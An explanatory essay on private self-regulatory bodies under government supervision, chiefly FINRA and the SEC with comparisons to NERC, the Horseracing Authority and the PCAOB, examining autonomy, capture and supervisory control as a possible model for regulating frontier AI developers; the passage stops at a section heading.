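# Self-regulatory safety bodies under government supervision: autonomy, control and the case of frontier AI

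## What is a supervised self-regulatory body, and what counts as autonomy?

A self-regulatory body is a private organisation that writes or enforces rules for its members' profession or industry. The term in American law is self-regulatory organization (SRO). Some of these bodies answer only to their members, while others have a supervisor, a government agency with legal authority over them. In the United States, supervised bodies regulate stockbrokers, futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing. Several proposals made in 2026 use them as the pattern for regulating frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

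In one of those proposals, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) argued that such a system's independence has to come from the private body's board, because a president can now dismiss the heads of whichever agency supervises that body. But the agency can still overrule the board, so the board's independence depends a good deal on how the agency behaves.

### FINRA and the SEC

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American brokers, the firms and people who trade securities for customers. FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) describes the organisation as a private, not-for-profit membership body that works under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, but is "not part of the government".

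A listed company can choose its stock exchange, but a brokerage can register only with FINRA and must do so to trade securities, as Thomas noted in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026). In return, the statute on securities associations (published by GovInfo) opens membership to any registered broker without a disqualifying record. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) puts the membership at about 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered people.

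Most of FINRA's money comes from the same firms. Its operating revenue in 2025 was $1.66 billion, none of it from taxpayers. About 60% came from regulatory fees on members, 23% from charges for particular services (examinations, registrations, reviews of advertisements), and 17% from contract work, mainly for other regulators.

FINRA writes its own rules. It consults member firms, partly through 13 standing advisory committees, and its Board of Governors votes on the text before FINRA sends it to the SEC. FINRA's *Report on June Meeting* (2026), for example, records that the board approved a proposal to make permanent a pilot scheme that lets firms inspect branch offices remotely.

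The SEC can overrule FINRA on almost anything. GovInfo's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* sets out the SEC's powers to block a new rule, rewrite an existing one and set aside a penalty.

### Four arrangements on one scale

FINRA occupies one position among several. The scale below runs from the least government authority over the private body to the most.

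| Arrangement | Must firms take part? | Who settles the rules? | What can government do to the body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary association | No | The members | Nothing beyond ordinary law |
| Recognised private certifier | No, but a certificate brings a legal benefit | The certifier, within official standards | Withdraw recognition |
| Supervised body with compulsory membership | Yes | The body proposes and the supervisor approves | Veto, amend, penalise |
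| Association run by the state | Usually | Officials, directly or through leaders they choose | Anything |

The Frontier Model Forum is a voluntary association. According to Thomas, every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it in April 2026, and it coordinates their work on risk. No statute gives it authority, and no agency supervises it. Thomas puts the safety body that American nuclear operators created for themselves in the same class. A government regulator watches the nuclear plants closely, but no agency supervises the private body.

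A private certifier depends on official recognition, which gives its certificates legal effect and which the government can withdraw. Under California's SB-813, as the bill stood in April 2026, a state commission would license private organisations to verify AI companies, and companies that passed would gain some protection from liability. This is hardly self-regulation, since the companies have no direct part in setting the standards. It belongs on the scale because the government has real control over certifiers, even though companies don't have to use them.

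An association run by the state differs from FINRA in that officials choose its leaders and decide its policy, so its private form adds nothing to what a ministry could do by itself. The two may look much alike from outside, because a state-run association can also have members, dues and a board.

As a body moves along the scale, it loses freedom from government but, up to a point, gains power over its members. A developer that dislikes a Frontier Model Forum decision can leave the Forum. FINRA barred 187 people in 2025, and a barred broker has no other association to join. FINRA has this power because Congress made membership compulsory, and government supervision came with that requirement. A body may therefore be highly autonomous only because it has too little authority for government to need to control it.

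Direct regulation, where the agency does the work itself, lies beyond the end of the scale. An agency can also take back work it has delegated. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a market surveillance system that FINRA and the stock exchanges now run jointly. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC found shared control among 29 owners had made the system hard to administer, and that it intends to pay its own costs from money that Congress appropriates.

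### Why governments delegate, and why they then supervise

The usual reasons for delegating regulation to a private body are expertise, speed and money. FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024) gives all three, though it is the organisation's case for itself. Practitioners know where the bad practices are. A private body can also change its rules faster than a legislature can change a law. Thomas reports that minor FINRA rule changes take effect at once, though the SEC has 60 days to reverse them, and that a full revision often takes a few months. The industry also pays for the body's work.

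The volume of FINRA's work supports the argument about money. In 2025 FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations of firms and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by specific concerns. A bill before Congress would transfer these duties to the SEC. In The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*, Jon Glass, a financial crime consultant, asked whether the SEC had the resources for them. Hundreds of SEC employees had left in the previous year. Some of the regulated firms would still like the change. Larry Shumbres, who runs a technology company that serves financial advisers, said they would all prefer to report directly to the SEC, partly because it has fewer rules.

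Thomas, who favours the model, concedes that Congress could in theory let a government agency charge the industry, pay market salaries and follow quicker procedures, so none of this proves that the regulator has to be private. He replies that Congress does not write such statutes for agencies but has repeatedly written them for self-regulatory bodies. That argument rests on what Congress has usually done, and a different legislature might act differently.

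Governments supervise because a group of competitors with legal power over its own market will be tempted to misuse it. The statute guards against this by forbidding FINRA's rules from fixing commissions or minimum profits, discriminating unfairly between customers or brokers, or burdening competition unnecessarily. Such a body may also do too little. Thomas points out that a self-regulatory body left to itself would serve its own interests best by writing one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stopping, so he relies on the threat of government rules to keep it working. The private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule, also requires government supervision when private parties exercise government power.

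### Autonomy from government and autonomy from industry

"Autonomy" can mean freedom from the supervisor or freedom from the regulated firms, and a self-regulatory body may have one without the other. Control here means the supervisor's ability to determine the body's decisions, by order or by pressure. Capture occurs when the firms that a regulator or self-regulatory body is meant to regulate steer it instead.

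Suppose FINRA's staff draft a rule that would make brokers disclose a profitable charge that few customers notice. If the large firms persuade the board to drop it, FINRA has failed to keep its autonomy from industry. If the board wants the rule but drops it after an SEC official indicates that the agency does not, FINRA has failed to keep its autonomy from government. If the firms first persuade the SEC to pressure a board they already partly control, FINRA has failed to keep its autonomy from either. In all three cases, the public sees only that no rule was issued.

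Reducing the risk of industry capture can increase the risk of government interference, and vice versa. An active supervisor may protect the public from a captured body, but it can also bully an honest one. Thomas argues that a board with a majority of outsiders is attractive partly because it might resist both industry and the supervisor. Whether it does depends largely on who the outsiders are.

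Formal autonomy is the decision-making freedom that statutes and charters give a body, while practical autonomy is its ability to reach and keep decisions that its supervisor dislikes. FINRA has little formal autonomy in rulemaking because the SEC can rewrite any of its rules, but Thomas observes that the SEC seldom uses this power. This might mean that FINRA has more freedom than the statute suggests, or it might equally reflect anticipatory compliance, in which a body chooses what it expects its supervisor to want so that the supervisor never has to intervene. Counting formal vetoes cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it also misses informal pressure, meaning threats, requests or inducements that change a decision without a formal order.

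### Five areas to check

Autonomy is easier to judge area by area than as a whole, because a body may be free to spend its money but not to write its own rules. The useful areas to examine are rules, people, money, enforcement and publication.

Rules leave the best public record, because the SEC has to publish each proposal that FINRA files and invite comments on it. But the record starts at filing, so if FINRA's staff drop a draft after a discouraging conversation with the SEC, no published document has to mention it. The evidence to look for is a proposal that the body pursued despite its supervisor's known opposition, and what happened to that proposal.

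The SEC appoints none of FINRA's board members. The board has 22 seats: ten for industry governors, eleven for public governors and one for the chief executive. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a broker-dealer or a self-regulatory body. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and the board appoints the other governors from a list its nominating committee draws up. According to FINRA, the board's chair is Scott Curtis, chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial, whom the large firms re-elected in July 2026.

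The by-law in FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires more public than industry governors, which in principle protects the board from capture. In PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review*, lawyers who represent investors objected that many public governors have had long careers in the securities industry and that few are known mainly as advocates for investors. The August 2026 board list partly supports this objection. The eleven public governors included a former finance chief of Piper Sandler and a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley, both securities firms. But they also included the general counsel of a Texas teachers' pension fund and two former directors of the SEC's trading and markets division, so the board has personal ties to its supervisor too. Career histories don't show how governors vote, so they are weaker evidence than a voting record would be.

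Even the formal public majority on FINRA's board may not last. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026), a report on a small news site, FINRA has asked the SEC to approve a board with an industry majority. The statute requires only that at least one director represent issuers and investors, so FINRA's formal autonomy from industry depends on a government decision.

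FINRA is more financially independent of the government than most agencies are, because it does not rely on an appropriation that Congress could cut. The SEC does examine its budget, however, and FINRA must file every fee change with the SEC. The firms that fund FINRA could also put pressure on it. In 2025 FINRA's board gave them rebates of $150 million, and its 2026 budget sets operating expenses roughly 10% below the 2025 budget. FINRA attributes the rebates to its policy of breaking even over time and the savings to a reorganisation. Both explanations are plausible, and the accounts alone cannot show whether members asked for a cheaper and milder regulator. Fines also create a temptation to punish for the sake of income. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts the year's fines at $74.2 million, which FINRA may spend only on listed purposes, such as investor education, and only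 with approval from the board or its finance committee.

Enforcement covers whom to investigate, what to charge and how hard to punish. Changes in enforcement can be hard to interpret, as a recent case at FINRA shows. On 30 June 2026, FINRA released a review of its enforcement work by two outside experts, whose 24 recommendations included narrower demands for information and time limits on older cases. According to National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*, these would address many long-standing complaints from member firms. The review came out shortly after FINRA's supervisor, the SEC, revised its own enforcement manual. If FINRA now becomes gentler, it may be yielding to its members, following the SEC or correcting real unfairness, and quite possibly some mixture of these. Internal correspondence and a comparison of the cases FINRA dropped with those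 it kept would help distinguish these explanations.

Publication matters most when a body's findings could embarrass somebody. A good test of autonomy is whether the body can release an unwelcome finding, on time and in its own words, about a powerful member or its supervisor. Routine reports are weaker evidence. FINRA publishes its accounts, a budget summary and the uses of its fines, and the SEC publishes FINRA's rule filings, but neither the SEC nor the member firms have much reason to stop them. Censorship here means the use of government power, directly or through a private body, to suppress or punish speech or findings because of their content. An agency can make a body correct a false figure without censoring it, but making the body withhold an accurate figure because of what it reveals is censorship, even if the instruction comes in a friendly telephone call. If the body withholds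 that figure to spare its members, with no official involved, the problem is capture.

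## By what means can a supervisor control such a body?

A supervisor can act on a private body's rules, board, money, disciplinary cases or legal status, and it can pressure the people who run the body. American statutes grant these powers unevenly, as four examples show. The SEC supervises FINRA and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines the firms that audit listed companies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes standards to keep the electricity grid from failing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which mainly polices competition and consumer fraud, supervises the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, which sets doping and track-safety rules.

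The PCAOB belongs in the comparison because it is legally a private non-profit corporation, and it shows how much control an agency can have over one. It is not really self-regulatory, because the accounting profession does not run it. The U.S. Code's *Commission rules and enforcement* gives accountants only two of the board's five seats.

| | SEC over FINRA | FERC over NERC | FTC over the Horseracing Authority | SEC over the PCAOB |
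|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agency rewrite a rule? | Yes | No, it can only send a standard back | Yes, since December 2022 | Yes |
| Can it make the body address a subject? | It can add the rule itself | Yes, it can order a proposal | It can add the rule itself | It can add the rule itself |
| Who names the board? | Member firms and the board | NERC, under selection rules that FERC approves | The Authority, from names its nominating committee recommends | The SEC |
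| Who approves the money? | FINRA's board, though the SEC can suspend a fee change | The statute is silent; FERC approves the budget under its own regulations | The FTC, under a rule it wrote in 2023 | The SEC |
| Can the agency end the body's role? | Yes, after a hearing | The statute gives no procedure | No, the statute names the Authority | No, only Congress can dissolve it |

### Approving, rewriting and ordering rules

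All three agencies can approve or reject what the private bodies propose. On paper, they can't reject a rule merely because they would prefer a different one. The SEC must approve a FINRA rule it finds consistent with the securities statute, and the U.S. Code's *Federal Trade Commission oversight* sets a similar test for horse racing. FERC has more latitude. Under the U.S. Code, it may approve a standard it finds just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on questions of competition. These tests would not restrain a determined agency much, because phrases like "the public interest" leave a lot to judgement.

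A supervisor that can block a rule for going too far still can't make a reluctant body act, because rejecting a proposal leaves the old rule in force. The power to rewrite rules lets the supervisor make the change itself. To amend a FINRA rule, the SEC must publish the new text with its reasons, hear oral as well as written arguments, keep a transcript and explain which facts it relied on. Under the statute, as published on GovInfo, the amendment then counts as FINRA's rule and not the SEC's, so a broker who follows FINRA's rule book could be following a government decision.

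At first, the FTC could only approve or reject the Authority's proposals and recommend changes to those it rejected, though it could also issue an emergency rule to protect horses or the integrity of races and betting. In December 2022, after a federal appeals court found the FTC's supervision too weak, Congress gave it the power to rewrite the Authority's rules. The Cato Institute, which filed a brief against the arrangement, points out that the Authority's rules still bind the sport unless the FTC chooses to change them. The Authority therefore still sets the rules first, which gives it some advantage when its supervisor has many other industries to watch.

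FERC can't write a reliability standard, but it can order NERC to submit one on a specific matter. The statute also lets FERC take "such action as is necessary or appropriate" against NERC to secure compliance with its orders, so Thomas seems to go too far in arguing that FERC has no way to impose consequences for an inadequate response. But the statute doesn't specify what action FERC can take, and FERC still depends on NERC for the standard's wording. A reluctant NERC could probably comply with the letter of an order by submitting a weak draft.

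FERC can also approve a standard and order changes to it at the same time, so that the grid has a binding rule while a better one is developed. *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP–012–2 and Directing Modification* (2024) did this with a standard on preparing the grid for extreme cold, which NERC had submitted that February. FERC's *Electric utilities (Federal Power Act)*, a notice of proposed rules, applied the method on a larger scale. It proposed to make 83 standards mandatory while requiring significant improvements to many of them, and to keep another 24 pending until FERC had more information. It did not propose to send any back, so a count of returned standards would miss that FERC was setting much of NERC's future agenda.

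The 24 pending standards also show how a supervisor can use delay. The FTC has 60 days from publication to decide on a horse racing rule, but the electricity statute gives FERC no deadline for deciding on a standard.

A supervisor can influence all of a body's future rules by changing how the body makes them. FERC may propose changes to NERC's internal rules as well as approve changes NERC proposes. In one case recorded by the Energy Bar Association (2023), FERC approved a new manual for NERC's standard-setting process in September 2010, NERC proposed revisions that December to comply with FERC's order, and FERC approved them in August 2011. That October, FERC conditionally accepted other changes, including new bylaws for two of the regional organisations to which NERC delegates work.

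### One FINRA rule, from draft to approval

Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act governs the approval of FINRA's rules, and would govern the imagined rule that makes brokers disclose a profitable charge. The statute assigns each decision to "the Commission", meaning the commissioners who vote, and its approval procedure doesn't mention their staff. But the staff handle a filing before the commissioners vote and have several opportunities to change it.

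The SEC can first influence a FINRA rule while FINRA is still drafting it, and this is probably when the SEC's staff have the most influence. No deadline applies yet, and section 19(b) does not regulate conversations between the two staffs. An SEC official can warn that the draft has a legal problem, or suggest that a narrower version would be easier to approve. FINRA can easily change the text at this stage because its board hasn't voted and the public hasn't seen it.

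FINRA then files the text with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The SEC can return the filing only if it breaks the SEC's rules on form, and must do so within seven business days. It has up to 21 days if it tells FINRA within the first seven business days that the proposal is unusually long and complex or raises new regulatory issues. A returned filing counts as never received. Discussions about how to correct the form can easily extend to the substance of the proposal.

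The SEC must next publish a notice and invite comments. If FINRA has posted the proposal on its own website, the SEC has 15 days to send the notice to the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If it misses that deadline, the review period starts from the day FINRA posted the proposal, so SEC staff cannot delay a rule by failing to publish the notice.

Suppose the proposed rule is published on 4 January 2027. The SEC can't normally approve it until 30 days later, on 3 February. Meanwhile anyone may comment, and SEC staff can press FINRA to amend the text or answer the objections they find persuasive. If the rule mainly concerned trading in government bonds, the SEC would also have to consult the Treasury and reply to any of the Treasury's written comments.

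By 18 February, day 45, the SEC must approve the rule, reject it or open proceedings to decide whether to reject it. It can extend this deadline by up to 45 days, to 4 April, if it publishes its reasons for needing longer or if FINRA consents. The statute doesn't require the SEC to publish reasons when FINRA consents, so the staff have some incentive to ask for consent. FINRA has an incentive to agree, since the same office will handle its next filing.

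If the SEC opens proceedings, it must tell FINRA the possible grounds for rejection and offer a hearing. The notice gives FINRA a fairly clear idea of what to change. The SEC must make its final decision by 3 July, 180 days after publication, or by 1 September if it extends the deadline by a further 60 days. During this time, FINRA can amend the rule, or withdraw it so that the SEC does not have to reject it formally.

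If the SEC misses its deadline for deciding on a rule FINRA has proposed, the rule counts as approved. To stop a rule, the SEC has to reject it in writing or persuade FINRA to withdraw it.

New fees, interpretations of existing rules and purely administrative changes skip most of this procedure and take effect when FINRA files them. The SEC can suspend such a change within 60 days. If it does, it must open proceedings, and the statute bars FINRA from challenging the suspension in court. FINRA chooses how to label each filing, so it could present a contentious rule as an interpretation, but it would risk having the SEC suspend the rule.

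### Choosing the board and approving the budget

An agency that picks a body's leaders may rarely need to overrule them. The SEC appoints every member of the PCAOB for a five-year term. The statute's text allows early removal only for good cause and after a hearing, but the Supreme Court struck down those limits in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), so the SEC can now dismiss a member at will.

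The SEC has less power over FINRA's directors. It can remove one only after a hearing, and only for wilfully breaking the law or FINRA's rules, wilfully abusing the office, or failing without good reason to enforce the rules. It doesn't choose the replacement, who might hold the same views as the dismissed director. FERC influences NERC's board less directly, through the conditions for certification. It can certify an electricity reliability body only if that body's rules make it independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid, while giving those companies fair representation in the choice of directors.

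In horse racing, Congress gave the government no direct role in appointing directors. The U.S. Code's *Recognition of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority* requires five of the nine directors to come from outside the industry. A nominating committee of seven independent people selected the first board and now recommends candidates for vacancies. According to Daily Racing Form, officials from The Jockey Club, the Breeders' Cup, Keeneland and Churchill Downs, all prominent racing organisations, helped choose the committee. This is weak evidence of capture, because the committee's members had no direct connection to racing and included a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But it does show that the industry may gain influence over appointments when the government has no direct role in them. The FTC has some indirect influence, because it must approve the bylaws that set directors'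 terms and the procedure for filling vacancies.

An agency that controls a body's budget can weaken enforcement without changing a rule, because a body with fewer inspectors will find fewer violations. The U.S. Code's *Accounting standards* requires the PCAOB to get SEC approval for both its annual budget and the fee that listed companies and brokers pay to fund it. Section 19 gives the SEC no equivalent power over FINRA's budget.

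The FTC's experience suggests that a gap in a supervisor's power over the budget may not last. The original horse racing statute left the budget to the Authority's own board, which needed a two-thirds vote for any increase above 5%. In March 2023 the FTC, relying partly on its new power to rewrite the Authority's rules, required the Authority to submit each budget for approval. *Procedures for Oversight of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's Annual Budget*, the revised version of that requirement, lets the FTC alter any line of the budget. If the Authority expects to overspend a line by 10% or more, it must tell the FTC, which can stop it from moving money from elsewhere to cover the excess.

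The first review was slow. The Authority submitted its 2023 budget in June of that year and the FTC approved it on 5 December. The FTC has since brought the timetable forward, with submission by 1 August and a vote by 1 November or as soon afterwards as practicable. It also approved the 2024 budget, so it doesn't appear to have used its power to deprive the Authority of money. But the FTC derived its control of the budget from a general power over rules, and the SEC's power to rewrite FINRA's rules has very similar wording, including a reference to the body's "fair administration". FINRA's budget may therefore be less secure than the statute's silence implies.

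### Appeals, parallel enforcement and recognition

An agency that hears appeals can undo a body's punishments, and the body also learns from the agency's decisions which cases are worth bringing. The SEC can review a FINRA penalty at the request of the person punished or on its own initiative. It can confirm, reduce or cancel the penalty, but not increase it. For PCAOB penalties, the U.S. Code's *Commission oversight of the Board* also lets the SEC increase a penalty it considers inadequate.

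Horse racing has the most demanding form of review. Under the statute, as published by Counsel Stack, a sanctioned person who applies within 30 days gets a fresh hearing before an administrative law judge, an official who decides disputes within an agency. Under the U.S. Code's *Review of final decisions of the Authority*, the FTC can then hear additional evidence or return the case to the judge. The penalty stays in force during the review unless the judge or the FTC suspends it. These rights exist to protect the accused. Frequent reversals might only mean that the Authority prepares its cases badly, but reversals that consistently favoured politically connected stables would be more worrying.

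Appeals let a supervisor correct a body that punishes too harshly. Parallel enforcement, in which the agency brings its own cases, deals with one that is too lenient, because the body can't protect a member merely by dropping a case. FERC can order a utility to comply with a standard and fine it directly, whatever NERC decides. The SEC can discipline an audit firm that the PCAOB has taken no action against, and it can expel a brokerage from FINRA for serious misconduct.

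An agency can also take away part of a body's work. The SEC can relieve FINRA or the PCAOB of the duty to enforce particular provisions, but only by formal rule. The PCAOB would have trouble resisting in court, because by statute it needs the SEC's approval to sue or defend itself.

Withdrawing recognition is the most drastic step. Under the U.S. Code's *Registered securities associations*, a brokers' association gains its status by registering with the SEC, which can suspend the registration for up to a year or revoke it. The SEC must first hold a hearing and find that the association has broken the law or its own rules, can't comply with them, or has failed without good reason to enforce them. Full revocation isn't a very credible threat, because the SEC would have to replace the thousands of examinations and investigations FINRA carries out each year. The same provision lets the SEC restrict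 particular activities of the association, which would be much easier to do.

The Horseracing Authority and the PCAOB don't face this threat from their supervisors, because their survival depends on Congress. Congress named the Authority in its statute and provided that the PCAOB would last until an Act of Congress dissolved it.

### Informal pressure and powers that nobody uses

Informal pressure requires no separate legal power, but it works because the supervisor has formal ones. Suppose an SEC official telephones FINRA and asks it to drop the disclosure rule. FINRA is free to refuse, but its managers know without being reminded that the SEC will also examine FINRA, review its next fee increase and hear appeals from its penalties. The SEC can also apply pressure through FINRA's members. Brokerages that want something else from the SEC may urge FINRA's board to give way, and the board might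 then look captured by its members even though the pressure began with the government.

Often the official doesn't have to telephone. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A disclosure rule's strictness is scored from 0 to 10. The existing rule is at 3, FINRA wants 9 and the SEC wants 5. Each prefers the outcome closer to its own number, and each knows what the other wants.

If the SEC can only approve or reject, it will accept anything up to 7, because 7 is no further from its preferred 5 than the existing rule is. FINRA therefore proposes 7. If the SEC can also rewrite the proposal, but the hearings and paperwork are a nuisance equivalent to one point on the scale, it will accept anything between 4 and 6, so FINRA proposes 6. The SEC approves the proposal in both cases, yet FINRA has given up two points in the first and three in the second.

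The power to rewrite rules matters even more when the private body doesn't want change. Suppose FINRA is content with the existing rule, at 3, and the SEC wants 8. A veto doesn't help the SEC, because FINRA will propose nothing. If the SEC can rewrite the rule but would accept one that falls a point short to avoid doing so, FINRA does best to propose 7 itself. Thomas's argument that the threat of government rules will keep an industry body working relies on the same logic.

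Requirements to publish reasons and hold hearings make it harder for a supervisor to rewrite a rule, so they can give a private body more freedom even if the supervisor never goes through them. In the original case of the example, if the SEC lost two points instead of one by rewriting a rule, FINRA could propose 7 and get it.

Real agencies are less predictable than this. FINRA may misjudge what the SEC will accept, and the SEC must approve any rule consistent with the statute, so it is less free to reject rules than the example assumes. If FINRA were prepared to fight a rejection, it could hold out for more. The public record would also look the same if the two had agreed on 7 from the start.

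### Which powers leave a public record

The SEC leaves the fullest record when it rewrites a FINRA rule, because it must publish the text of the change and the reasons for it, and keep a transcript of oral argument. When it approves a rule in the ordinary way, the record contains the proposal, the comments and the decision. The SEC must also make findings on the record before it removes a FINRA director or revokes FINRA's registration.

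Public records of budgets and appointments are less consistent. The FTC publishes the Horseracing Authority's proposed budget, allows 14 days for comments and then votes on it. The statute that gives the SEC approval of the PCAOB's budget doesn't itself require a public comment period. The SEC's appointments to the PCAOB are public, but the statute doesn't require the SEC to explain why it passed over other candidates.

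Records are weakest for what happens before a formal decision, such as when FINRA drops a draft or agrees to a delay. An official who wants to avoid defending a decision in public so has good reason to act early and informally. More demanding procedures for using the formal powers may make this more tempting, though they also give the private body more room to resist.

Even a full public record can mislead people who look only at the outcome. FERC's 2024 decision on the cold-weather standard counts as an approval in any tally, but people have to read the order to find out what FERC told NERC to change.

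## Did American securities self-regulation turn into government regulation?

The SEC has supervised private securities regulators since 1934, and Congress has repeatedly given it more power over them. Several scholars argue that these private bodies have effectively become government regulators. Their argument is fair for rulemaking, where the SEC's legal authority has grown enormously, but weaker for everyday work, because private bodies have taken over some jobs the SEC used to do itself.

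### A shotgun behind the door

Stock exchanges already policed their own members when Congress passed the Securities Exchange Act in 1934, after the 1929 crash. The Act left the exchanges in charge of that work and put the new SEC over them. It set up no similar body for brokers who traded over the counter, meaning directly with customers and one another. Peirce (2015), in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority*, explains that those brokers instead had a code of fair competition, which the industry wrote and President Franklin Roosevelt made legally binding with his approval. The Supreme Court soon struck down the statute behind such codes because it unlawfully gave away legislative power.

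The immediate cause of the Maloney Act of 1938 was the court defeat that ended the code, not a new scandal. The SEC and the industry persuaded Congress to let brokers form associations and register them with the SEC. An association's rules had to prevent fraud, provide for discipline and protect investors. In 1939 the SEC approved the first one, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). Brokers could choose whether to join, and no rival association registered. NASD was designed to be close to its members, and until 1996 its by-laws guaranteed them a majority on the board.

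Officials at the time expected to do fairly little. The Cato Institute quotes William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, as saying of the exchanges that government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". He hoped never to use it. George Mathews, an SEC commissioner, told investment bankers in October 1938 that the industry should eventually play the main part in regulating itself, leaving the SEC to deal mostly with people who obeyed the rules only when forced to.

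Before 1975, the SEC's powers over self-regulatory bodies were too drastic for most occasions. According to its 1996 report on NASD, the agency could generally respond to a failing body only by ending its registration or by writing rules of its own. It rarely used these powers. In 1966 it began proceedings to withdraw the registration of the San Francisco Mining Exchange, which had repeatedly failed to enforce the law. The threat of closure was much less credible for NASD, because closing it would have left thousands of brokers without a regulator.

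A special study of the securities markets in 1963 found that over-the-counter dealers were refusing to trade at prices they had quoted and were trading ahead of their customers' orders. It also found that committees of members were setting wide gaps between buying and selling prices, and warned that the market might look more competitive than it was.

### New powers in 1975, new members in 1983

Congress overhauled the system in 1975. Around 1970 many brokerages had failed, some because they couldn't keep up with their paperwork, and for decades exchange rules had fixed the commissions that customers paid. In a summary of the bill quoted by Peirce, a Senate committee credited self-regulation with serving the industry well overall but found serious deficiencies in it. Lawyers had long disagreed about how far the SEC could amend a self-regulatory body's rules. The 1975 amendments settled this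 by giving the SEC clear power to amend them, and also required SEC approval for new rules.

The SEC also gained milder penalties, which let it punish a self-regulatory body for being too close to its members without abolishing it. Between 1980 and 1992 it censured the Philadelphia and Boston stock exchanges, the Chicago Board Options Exchange and a clearing company in the Midwest, which also paid a $2 million penalty. Most of these cases concerned a failure to enforce rules against members.

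Eight years later, Congress moved work the other way, from the SEC to NASD. In the early 1960s the SEC had asked for a law requiring every broker to join NASD, but Congress told it to regulate the non-members itself. By 1983 SEC staff were directly supervising about 600 firms. The SEC concluded that this was a poor use of its resources, and that its rulemaking and data collection for these firms would stay weak unless it spent more. At the SEC's request, Congress abolished the programme and made membership compulsory.

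In 1983 a government programme closed and its firms moved to NASD, a private body, which does not fit a simple account of government steadily absorbing private regulation. The SEC's staff later explained that the agency gave up little by this change, since it would still review all of NASD's rules and hear complaints about its performance. The authority the SEC had gained in 1975 therefore made it easier for the agency to hand over the work.

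### What NASD knew about Nasdaq

NASD created the electronic stock market Nasdaq in 1971, then owned and regulated it for the next quarter of a century. Dealers called market makers ran the trading. Each quoted a price at which it would buy a share and a higher price at which it would sell, and the difference, called the spread, was part of its income. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar.

The SEC's investigation found that market makers quoted many shares only in even eighths. A market maker might offer $20¼ or $20½, but never $20⅛. This made the smallest possible gap between the best buying and selling prices 25 cents instead of 12½. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at once would lose at least $250 to the spread, when the loss could have been as low as $125 in a freer market. Market makers sometimes harassed or refused to trade with those who broke the convention.

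NASD had evidence of this by 1990, when its trading committee discussed how rigid prices were. In August 1993 *Forbes* reported that dealers who narrowed their spreads received calls complaining about it. In comments on the article to colleagues, a senior NASD executive wrote of the calls, "I believe this to be true." A NASD survey later that year found that large investors were worried about collusion. NASD investigated none of this evidence. When the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published evidence in 1994 that pointed to tacit collusion, NASD publicly denied the problem and set out to discredit their work with its own research.

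NASD also commissioned research from an outside economist under a contract that let it block publication by paying $1,000. It explained in an internal memorandum that poor results might bring bad publicity. Nothing in the SEC's account suggests that any government official asked for the clause. The clause would have let NASD suppress unwelcome findings to protect its market and its members, which is capture mixed with commercial self-interest rather than censorship.

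Dealers exerted their influence through NASD's committees. Staff needed a committee of members to authorise each disciplinary case, and the same committees then judged the cases and approved settlements. Market makers particularly disliked certain firms that traded heavily through Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders. NASD listed a telephone number for reporting those firms, sent examiners to inspect them and delayed the membership applications of other firms likely to trade the same way.

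It was much gentler with the larger brokerages. The SEC counted the formal cases that NASD brought under three market rules against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange:

| Offence | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to trade at a quoted price | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Quoting too wide a spread | 4 | 17 | 19 | 65 | 44 |
| Breaking trade-reporting rules | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

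Cases about refused trades and trade reporting jumped in 1995, after NASD learned that the SEC was worried about those subjects but before the SEC sanctioned it in August 1996. This is probably about as clear as evidence of anticipatory compliance gets in public data, and here the compliance probably helped investors. Cases about wide spreads also multiplied as newspapers took up the subject, but that rise is less reassuring because the SEC thought the rule being enforced might itself give dealers a reason to stop one another from narrowing their quotes.

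The report is the SEC's case against a body it supervised, and NASD neither admitted nor denied the findings. But much of the evidence came from NASD's own papers and thousands of hours of traders' recorded phone calls. The Justice Department, which investigated separately, found no express agreement among all the dealers. The SEC accepted that but argued that the convention harmed investors whether or not anyone had explicitly agreed to it.

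The SEC's record was not especially good either. It had been able to rewrite NASD's rules since 1975, yet it opened its formal inquiry only in the autumn of 1994, after the economists' paper and a wave of investor lawsuits. It had even temporarily approved rule changes limiting access to the small-order system, as the market makers wanted. The report concedes that the SEC shared responsibility for overseeing the market. Despite its wide legal powers, the SEC had for years exercised little practical control over NASD, which its own members dominated.

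The settlement took power away from the dealers. Their committees lost the right to block disciplinary cases, professional hearing officers began to preside over hearings, and NASD promised its staff independence from members' commercial interests. It also committed $100 million over five years to surveillance and enforcement. Earlier in 1996, NASD had given people from outside the industry a majority on its board, largely following the advice of a committee it had appointed under former senator Warren Rudman. Most of the power the dealers lost therefore stayed inside NASD, with outside directors and professional staff. But the SEC had shown that it could redesign a private body by threatening it with an enforcement case.

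### One private regulator for brokers

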